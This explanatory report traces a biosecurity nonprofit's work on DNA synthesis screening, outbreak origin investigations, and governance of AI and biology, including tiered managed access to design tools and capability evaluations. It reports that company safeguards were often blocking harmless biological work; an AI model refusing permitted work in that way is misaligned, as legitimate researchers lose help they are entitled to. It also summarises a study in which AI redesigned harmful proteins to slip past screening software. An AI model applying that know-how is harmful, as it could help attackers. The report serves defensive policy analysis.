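IBBIS can encourage DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, but only governments can require it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts how American policy has gone back and forth. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010, revised it in 2023 and then used an executive order to make screening a condition of federal funding. Another order in 2025 undid this and left the future of screening uncertain. In June 2026 scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for a legal requirement to screen in an open letter in GEN, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

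A national policy followed on November 5, 2026, which will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from approved suppliers, who must verify customers and screen orders. The rules will take effect in stages over 340 days, according to 王 (2026), whose Chinese article *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* is based on a report in *Science*.

Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress. Other specialists quoted in the article pointed out that the policy does not cover researchers without federal money, other countries, or the many benchtop machines already in use. The agency that has to make the policy work has also received too little money to do so. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls for Congress to extend the rules to all customers.

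The policy may still affect companies abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argued that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep access to American buyers, even without an international agreement. If so, American purchasing rules could do more to close the gap than years of persuasion from Geneva. The Common Mechanism could help small companies, which would still need an affordable way to comply.

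### The Bio Funders Compact

DNA orders come fairly late in a project, after someone has agreed to pay for it. Yassif wanted funders to consider the dangers before then, and in 2021 she was already describing a pledge they might sign. Investors in startups had told NTI that it was too early to raise biosecurity with a new company. Other investors would ask their companies only to obey the law, for fear of putting those companies at a disadvantage.

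NTI launched the pledge in June 2024 with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine research. NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact to Integrate Biosecurity into Life Science Research Funding* (2024) lists NTI, CEPI, Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund as the founding signatories. They promised to review proposals for biosafety and biosecurity before funding them, and to assess afterward whether researchers followed good practice. Each would also write a plan for doing this, put someone in charge of it and share what it learned.

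These are sensible promises, but the first organizations to make them already cared about pandemics. Yassif had told Wiblin that the US government, which funds a huge amount of biological research, could help the whole field if it got its reviews right. The National Institutes of Health, the US agency that spends tens of billions of dollars a year, was not a founding signatory. A year later, NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices* (2025) described "a growing coalition" that had met to compare methods, and previewed a tool for judging risky proposals. The only signatories it named were CEPI, Sentinel Bio and the Global Health Security Fund.

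### Investigating outbreaks of unknown origin

Yassif's main proposal for states was a way to find out where a suspicious outbreak came from. WHO investigates natural outbreaks, and the UN Secretary-General can investigate biological attacks. But NTI's *The Joint Assessment Mechanism* explains that the Secretary-General can act only if a state formally alleges that someone used a biological weapon, and no state ever has. Accidents and unexplained outbreaks do not qualify.

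WHO officials say their rules already let them investigate outbreaks that are not natural. But WHO depends on governments' trust for its everyday work, and might lose it by asking whether a government laboratory had caused a pandemic. COVID-19 exposed the problem. A WHO advisory group's June 2025 report left the question of the virus's origin open, and critics blamed both poor cooperation and the report itself, according to IPS's *Four Years Later, Still No Clarity* (2025).

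NTI first proposed a Joint Assessment Mechanism in 2020, after an exercise on an engineered pathogen. It would be a small permanent team in the Secretary-General's office, with outside experts listed in advance so that governments could not fight over the names during a crisis. Between emergencies, the team would combine disease reports with public information such as satellite images and scientific papers.

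WHO would be the first to investigate an outbreak. If the origin remained unclear, WHO could ask for help or the Secretary-General could assign the case to the team. The team would decide what evidence was missing and use existing WHO or UN staff to collect it. If the outbreak was natural, the case would return to WHO. Evidence of an attack could lead to a formal UN investigation, and the Secretary-General would decide how to handle an accident.

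Angela Kane and Yassif argued in 2023 that finding the source of a pandemic was "too important a task to leave to national governments". Kane, a former head of the UN's disarmament office, was advising NTI on the proposal. An independent finding would be harder to dismiss than one from a rival's intelligence agency.

The most serious difficulty is that investigators need the cooperation of the country where the outbreak began, and NTI's white paper does not resolve how to secure it. Data gathered remotely might raise suspicions but would rarely prove what a particular laboratory had in its freezers. The paper also acknowledges that if the team found signs of an attack but no state was willing to make an allegation, the situation would be no different from today's.

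Speed would also be a problem. NTI wants the mechanism to begin an assessment within 48 hours of UN authorization, but according to the white paper, sending a team into the field would take at least weeks. The mechanism could still meet the 48-hour target if it started work on data before a team arrived.

Yassif worried that nobody might ever use the mechanism if the test for using it were too strict, and that an easy test would invite frivolous or political investigations. NTI proposes leaving the decision to use it to the Secretary-General, who could also create the mechanism without a General Assembly vote, although it would still need broad support from governments.

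NTI has worked to win that support. About 100 people attended a meeting in Vienna in June 2022, according to NTI (2022), and Austria's ambassador to the UN hosted diplomats in November 2023. Governments have not adopted the mechanism.

### Openness under the Biological Weapons Convention

Yassif also wanted governments to be more open about their biological research, so that rivals would not mistake defensive work for a weapons program. The natural forum for this was the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which had a support staff of three and an annual budget of about $1.5 million when she spoke to Wiblin.

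Governments had already tried something more ambitious, studying verification methods from 1991 and negotiating an agreement from 1994. The United States withdrew from the talks in 2001, and many people blamed it for their failure. Yassif thought that was too simple and argued that the talks were already in deep trouble. She drew on an article by Kenneth Ward, who had been involved on the American side and who she acknowledged was hardly neutral.

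Developing countries wanted technology, money and looser export controls. Some governments wanted to define violations by a list of pathogens and quantities, while others feared this would make everything off the list look permitted. Some wanted surprise inspections to go through the Security Council, where a few countries have vetoes. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of these disputes could have blocked the agreement. She said some negotiators still believed they had been close to a deal.

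NTI now emphasizes transparency and confidence in compliance. In 2024 it brought together more than 30 experts to discuss this, according to its *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*. NTI says it also held a workshop on discouraging states from developing biological weapons, a week before a BWC working group met in Geneva.

The convention still has no inspection system. Voluntary openness is easier to agree on than inspections and can help honest governments reassure one another, but a government with a secret weapons program can show visitors only its legitimate laboratories. Even a thorough visit might not reveal weapons work, because it uses much of the same equipment and knowledge as legitimate research. Many poorer countries also regard biological attack as a Western preoccupation and would rather have help with the diseases they face every day, a position Yassif thought entirely reasonable.

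### The 2021 exercise and the monkeypox rumors

In 2021, NTI and the Munich Security Conference ran a tabletop exercise about a fictional monkeypox outbreak. NTI published its report late that year and recommended an international body much like the future IBBIS. In 2022, real monkeypox cases appeared in several countries at about the time the fictional outbreak was supposed to begin. The report spread on social media, where some people took it as evidence of a plot.

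NTI responded with a statement and a list of questions and answers. It acknowledged that the dates roughly matched and said the scenario was fictional.

The coincidence is weaker evidence than it looks. People who design such exercises often choose a real disease and a date in the near future, because officials take a plausible crisis more seriously. Monkeypox was already a known human disease. NTI had also published its scenario months before the outbreak, which conspirators would be unlikely to do. A trusted international investigator might help answer rumors like these, but people who thought NTI had planned the outbreak would probably not have trusted one that NTI had proposed.

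## Artificial intelligence, Yassif's departure and Jake Jordan's appointment, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, while NTI was still preparing to launch IBBIS, Yassif's team carried out its first study of artificial intelligence. The subject was closely related to DNA screening. Companies that make DNA see a design only when a customer orders it, and AI was changing the earlier step of creating the design. NTI ran the study through BIRRI, and Yassif was one of its five authors.

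The technology plainly influenced the study's timing. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a year earlier, and NTI released the study in London alongside the British government's AI Safety Summit, according to NTI's *Urgent Steps Needed to Safeguard Rapidly Advancing AI-Bioscience Technologies*. A biosecurity group with different donors might well have turned to AI that autumn too. In the study's acknowledgments, NTI thanks Fidelity Charitable, which distributes money on behalf of individual donors, so whose money it was isn't clear from them.

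### Language models and biological design tools

For *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences* (2023), Carter, Wheeler and colleagues interviewed more than 30 experts in AI, biosecurity, biological research and the governance of new technology. They discussed their early findings with the interviewees and others at an online workshop in August 2023. They did not seek consensus, and the recommendations were their own.

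They distinguished general language models, such as ChatGPT, from biological design tools. A language model learns from human text and answers questions in ordinary words. The worry was that someone with little training could use one to learn about known pathogens and find equipment or contractors. But that person would still need money, materials and practical laboratory skills, which are hard to learn from text.

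A design tool is trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and proposes new molecules. In 2023 using one took some expertise, and nobody knew whether such tools would ever reliably design something as complicated as a pathogen. But they might help a skilled attacker produce toxins or pathogens more harmful than any found in nature, while language models might increase the number of people able to attempt an attack.

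Some of the interviewees doubted that a language model was much more help than a search engine, but that view was soon out of date. Teran reported in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, written for NTI, that by late 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were outperforming human experts on a test of virology questions. Several leading companies had also concluded that without safeguards their models might help a novice make a biological weapon. In July 2026 the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* judged that language models could give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen.

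The point about laboratory skill held up better, at least for a while. Teran (2026) wrote that in the first studies of real work, AI did not yet significantly help novices with hands-on laboratory tasks, though it helped a great deal with computational biology.

Carter and colleagues recommended an international forum on AI and biology, faster national rule-making, and wider use of existing safeguards such as testing models for dangerous abilities. They also wanted laws requiring DNA screening and more investment in pandemic preparedness. NTI had long supported these last two measures and now had a new argument for them in AI.

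### The AIxBio Global Forum

NTI then set up the forum. According to NTI (2024), it held a planning meeting on January 11, 2024, and a first full meeting online that April. More than 25 people took part, NTI reported, including representatives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and experts from China, India, Nigeria, Britain and the United States. In June, participants at a BIRRI meeting in Cambridge, England, worked on a research agenda and on how the forum should operate.

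Two working groups with more than 50 experts in total met that autumn. One dealt with safeguards for design tools, and the other with forecasting, risk assessment and the testing of AI models.

NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* puts the forum's membership at more than 25 and names those who agreed to be listed. They include people from Google DeepMind, the DNA company Twist Bioscience, the research organization RAND, Tianjin University and the Chinese AI safety group Concordia AI. Google DeepMind is the only leading AI developer on the list. Other members are Piers Millett of IBBIS, which NTI created, and Claire Qureshi of Sentinel Bio, which has paid for some of NTI's AI work. These ties make the forum less of an outside check on NTI than its range of countries might suggest.

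More than 35 experts joined the forum in issuing NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* (2025), which warned that AI could make it easier to get the knowledge and troubleshooting help needed to "design, build, and deploy a dangerous biological agent". The signatories asked governments, industry, scientists and funders to act urgently to prevent misuse without losing the benefits. The measures they wanted included technical safeguards, according to NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. NTI also arranged an event on the statement in Geneva during a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's working group (*A Call to Action*, 2025).

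### How managed access would work

Managed access means giving a risky tool only to vetted users. NTI's *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools* (2024) proposed a written framework for biodesign tools. Carter and Butchello published one, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, in January 2026 with funding from Sentinel Bio.

The developer first assesses how much the tool could help someone cause harm. Carter and Butchello list eight kinds of tool and possible misuses of each, adapted from an index by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. A tool may deserve a higher rating if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything known, or works across many organisms. A model that predicts whether proteins will interact would be at level 1, while one trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked by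 its developers against new laboratory results would be at level 4.

The developer next decides how much of the tool to hand over. Anyone who downloads a complete model can remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can never get it back. A user who reaches the model through an application programming interface (API) only sends requests to a computer that the host controls. The host can then watch for odd patterns of use and refuse requests. Because of this oversight, API users face the checks that would apply to the full model one level down:

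| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

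A user needs a working email address or phone number and a link to a suitable institution or group to count as identifiable and legitimate. To establish a reason for access, the developer might ask for a video call or government identification, and look for publications or other signs that the user belongs to the scientific community. To verify a specific project, the developer would check grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans. Licenses for level 3 and 4 tools would forbid users from sharing them.

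Even the strictest of these checks are lighter than those DNA companies often make before selling a risky sequence, which is reasonable because a digital design can't infect anyone.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) also proposed checking users, with three tiers inspired by rules against money laundering. It argued that filtering a tool's requests and outputs is poorly suited to biology, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do.

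The rating is a weak point. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that a good assessment requires knowledge of how weapons programs work and where they get stuck, and that many developers have no access to people with that knowledge. A small laboratory that wants everyone to use its new tool also has a reason to rate it at level 1.

### Objections to managed access

Biologists have strong norms of openness, and most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to release their data and tools. Several developers told NTI that they had to negotiate with publishers over what to hold back. Carter and Butchello would treat peer review and checking results as legitimate reasons for access, even to the full model. They also point to existing restrictions. For example, GISAID, a database of virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address.

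This answer works well for reviewers, since a journal editor can vouch for them. It works less well for an outsider with an unusual idea and no project yet, who would have downloaded the tool and tried it if it had been openly released.

Legitimacy checks also favor people at rich, well-known institutions. Carter and Butchello acknowledge this bias, particularly against researchers in poorer countries, and want flexible criteria. Their interviewees suggested free or cheap access, and human judgment instead of automatic rejection. Carter and Butchello also argue that an open model isn't necessarily accessible, since running it takes computing power and technical skill. An API supplies the computing power and makes the tool easier to use.

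That is a good argument for hosting tools, but a developer could host a tool and also publish it openly. The people who most need a human to review their application will often be applying to small academic teams with no one free to do it. Carter and Butchello's solution is shared platforms, which would be expensive to run. Some foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee thought some scientists would hesitate to identify themselves in case their research interests made them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

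Enforcement is the hardest problem. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) pointed out that design tools need less computing power than language models and that their developers often release them openly. Teran's winter scan gives the example of AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. DeepMind restricted access to it, but six months later another group released Boltz-1, an open model of comparable ability that took a quarter of the computing power to train. A developer that restricts its model may therefore delay wide access by only a few months.

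Carter and Butchello rely mostly on incentives, such as cheap computing for developers who follow the rules. These might attract a university laboratory with a small budget, but they would do little to stop a developer determined to publish everything, and the framework has no penalty for doing so.

Control of data looks more promising. New experimental results on dangerous pathogens are scarce and expensive to produce, so a rival can copy a model's design much more easily than the measurements used to train it. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) described NTI's framework and a proposal in *Science* for governing biological data as complementary approaches to the same problem.

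### The winter 2025–2026 horizon scan

NTI's horizon scans are regular reviews of what AI can do in biology and what may come next. Teran, a consultant, drew on interviews and discussions with 21 experts in late 2025 for the winter edition, which NTI published in March 2026.

The experts disagreed about AI models that write DNA sequences, which some found revolutionary and others underwhelming. Some thought biologists already had enough data and needed only a smarter system to connect it, while others thought the data too messy for major advances. They were also divided over whether AI companies would keep up their voluntary safety practices.

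Teran thought that in 2 to 5 years language models would probably manage biological work at least as well as human experts. Her nearer forecasts covered the next 6 to 18 months, which takes them to about the middle of 2027. Her follow-up, Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, describes what had happened by the spring:

| Winter forecast | Position in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents would work much better with biological software | Coding agents had made computational biology easier, and OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind could connect to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources |
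| Systems would design, run and refine experiments in a loop | GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 experiments with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks |
| Laboratories would move toward rooms that need no people | Automated laboratories could handle particular procedures but not a researcher's full range of tasks |
| New protein and genome models would need less laboratory testing | Protein design had improved steadily, but large biological models still struggled with unfamiliar cases |

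Teran concluded that the trends were "largely continuing as expected". But she was grading her own forecast, and she had stopped collecting most of her evidence around April 1, only weeks after the winter edition came out. One of the advances she cited, the protein design tool RFdiffusion3, dates from December 2025. The early results are good, but they are little evidence of anyone's ability to forecast 18 months ahead.

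Access to biological tools developed less smoothly than the winter scan had suggested. Teran had expected simpler interfaces to let people with limited expertise use these tools. By spring, some experts thought efforts to connect language models to outside biological tools had paused, and interviews suggested that company safeguards were often blocking harmless work. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind only through a program for trusted users.

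In April Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release because of its hacking abilities and gave it only to vetted partners. Reports of unauthorized access followed within days. Mythos was a much more tempting target than most protein design tools, but Anthropic also had far more money for security than a university laboratory does.

Evidence of actual misuse came in September 2026, when Anthropic documented, for the first time, incidents that could support the development of biological weapons, and Google reported a single case, according to NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit*. Scientists had also used AI to produce new viruses, and in the same month Guerra (2026) argued in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that there was still time to build layered defenses. The winter scan had already described an early case, in which 16 of 302 AI-designed versions of a virus that infects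 bacteria were viable.

Teran had also said the 18 months would show whether voluntary safety practices could keep up. The American purchasing rules of November 2026 are a move toward mandatory ones, but they cover synthetic DNA and the machines that make it, not AI design tools.

### From Yassif to Jordan

NTI advertised Yassif's job on September 16, 2025, at a salary of $250,000 to $280,000. The new vice president would lead a team of nine, raise money and speak for NTI on topics ranging from disease surveillance to dual-use research. NTI's *Vice President, Global Biological Policy and Programs* (2025) mentions emerging technology several times but never names AI. NTI evidently still wanted someone to run a broad biological program after two years of growing work on AI.

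Yassif stepped down at the end of 2025. She stayed for a time as a consultant, and in early 2026 she wrote an article for NTI in favor of managed access. NTI now lists her as former staff, affiliated with the company Technology Governance Solutions. It gives no reason for her departure.

NTI announced Jake Jordan's appointment on March 2, 2026. NTI did not say in the announcement who had led the team in January and February, and no interim head is publicly known.

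Jordan has a doctorate in chemical engineering. He spent almost a decade supporting the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military technology, and told NTI (2026) that he gradually began to worry about who else might use the biotechnology he was helping to develop. He joined NTI in 2018 to start BIRRI and left in 2020 to oversee contracts supporting DARPA. He also worked on Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine program, and helped create a health research agency similar to DARPA. Before returning to NTI, he ran a $400 million portfolio of scientific and engineering contracts.

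Christine Wormuth, NTI's chief executive, cited advances in AI and biology when she welcomed Jordan. He summed up his approach as "guardrails, not brakes". The slogan is slightly too optimistic, because checking users slows some of them down, and Jordan accepts that badly designed guardrails delay innovation.

He also presented the AI work as part of a long tradition. In an article for NTI's 25th anniversary, he wrote that NTI had funded the 2004 Fink Report on dual-use research. If so, NTI was funding work on the oversight of risky biology 13 years before Cameron arrived and Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the program.

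### The program under Jordan

Much of the AI work continued. Since 2024, the working group on design tools had been discussing how to record where a biological design came from. NTI and the software company Lattice Automation have built a prototype that records how someone generated or modified a sequence and signs the record with a cryptographic key. The record stays attached to the sequence, so a DNA company can see the sequence's history.

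The seal can reveal if someone later tampers with the record, but it doesn't make the design safe. A malicious user could choose a tool that keeps no records. The system would become more useful if most honest customers adopted it, because DNA companies could then examine orders without a record more closely.

Jordan justified this work with a study in *Science* in which researchers found that AI could redesign harmful proteins into variants that DNA screening software missed. Several organizations then collaborated on a patch, which raised detection to 72 percent on average and to 97 percent for the variants most likely to still work. The 97 percent figure matters more for safety because a protein that doesn't work is no threat, but that likelihood is an estimate, and some variants still got through. Microsoft and IBBIS put the study's riskier data and tools under tiered access, an approach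 NTI recommends.

The main new AI project is a working group on how to test models for dangerous biological abilities. NTI and Concordia AI launched it in the summer of 2026, with technical advice from SecureBio, an American biosecurity organization. NTI says the group will include evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States.

These evaluators can get different results from the same model. For example, a model may score differently if the tester sets its reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max", and published results don't always state the setting. The group plans a standard template for reporting such details. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* separates tests of what a model can do from tests of its safeguards and from studies of how much it helps people. None of them measures biological risk directly, because a high score on a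 written test may mean little if an attacker still lacks materials or laboratory skill.

Members may discuss only public information, and NTI does not publish their names. These rules probably make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to meet. But members cannot discuss the companies' unpublished results, which may be the most informative. The group will not certify any model.

NTI's contacts with China go beyond this group. Its *AIxBio Horizon Scans* lists a joint statement with the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association on biosecurity and responsible innovation, and Open Philanthropy's first large grant to the program included work in China. In September 2026, Nathan Paxton, a senior director on Jordan's team, argued that American efforts to deny China advanced AI might seem threatening to Beijing and change how China judges American intentions on biological weapons. Yassif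 had also worked to reduce suspicion between states.

Jordan has also continued the public health work. In 2026 NTI published an Africa Health Security Index, and on October 7 it hosted African ambassadors, American officials and donors to discuss how to use the results as funding changes. Later that month NTI reported on a meeting with The Elders, a group of former world leaders, where people of different generations discussed biological risks. Jordan has called the 2027 review conference of the Biological Weapons Convention an important opportunity to strengthen the treaty.

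### OpenAI's grant

On August 17, 2026, OpenAI announced grants to NTI and 13 other organizations. They will share $1 million, or about $71,000 each if OpenAI divides it equally. OpenAI is also offering up to $1 million in credits for using its models (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). Scientific American reported that each recipient could get that much in credits, but OpenAI describes it as the total for all the projects. Chalfant (2026), who received details from OpenAI, also describes it as a total in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*.

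NTI will study whether the law allows AI developers and biosecurity experts in different countries to share information about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and then design a basic system for sharing it. Hayley Severance, the program's deputy vice president, told Scientific American that people needed to "know the boundaries" of what they could discuss. She was particularly worried about sophisticated actors becoming more capable, the danger NTI had associated with design tools in 2023.

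The grant raises a question about NTI's independence, because OpenAI is one of the companies whose information such a system would need. OpenAI has an interest in how much NTI expects developers to disclose and in whether NTI finds legal obstacles. The grant is probably very small compared with the roughly $29.5 million that Open Philanthropy has given the program, so NTI could easily do without it, but it might find the hope of larger grants later harder to ignore.

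OpenAI said it wanted independent groups to challenge its ideas as well as build on them. It did not say in its announcement whether it can review the findings before publication. The projects will run for six months, and OpenAI expects the results in 2027.
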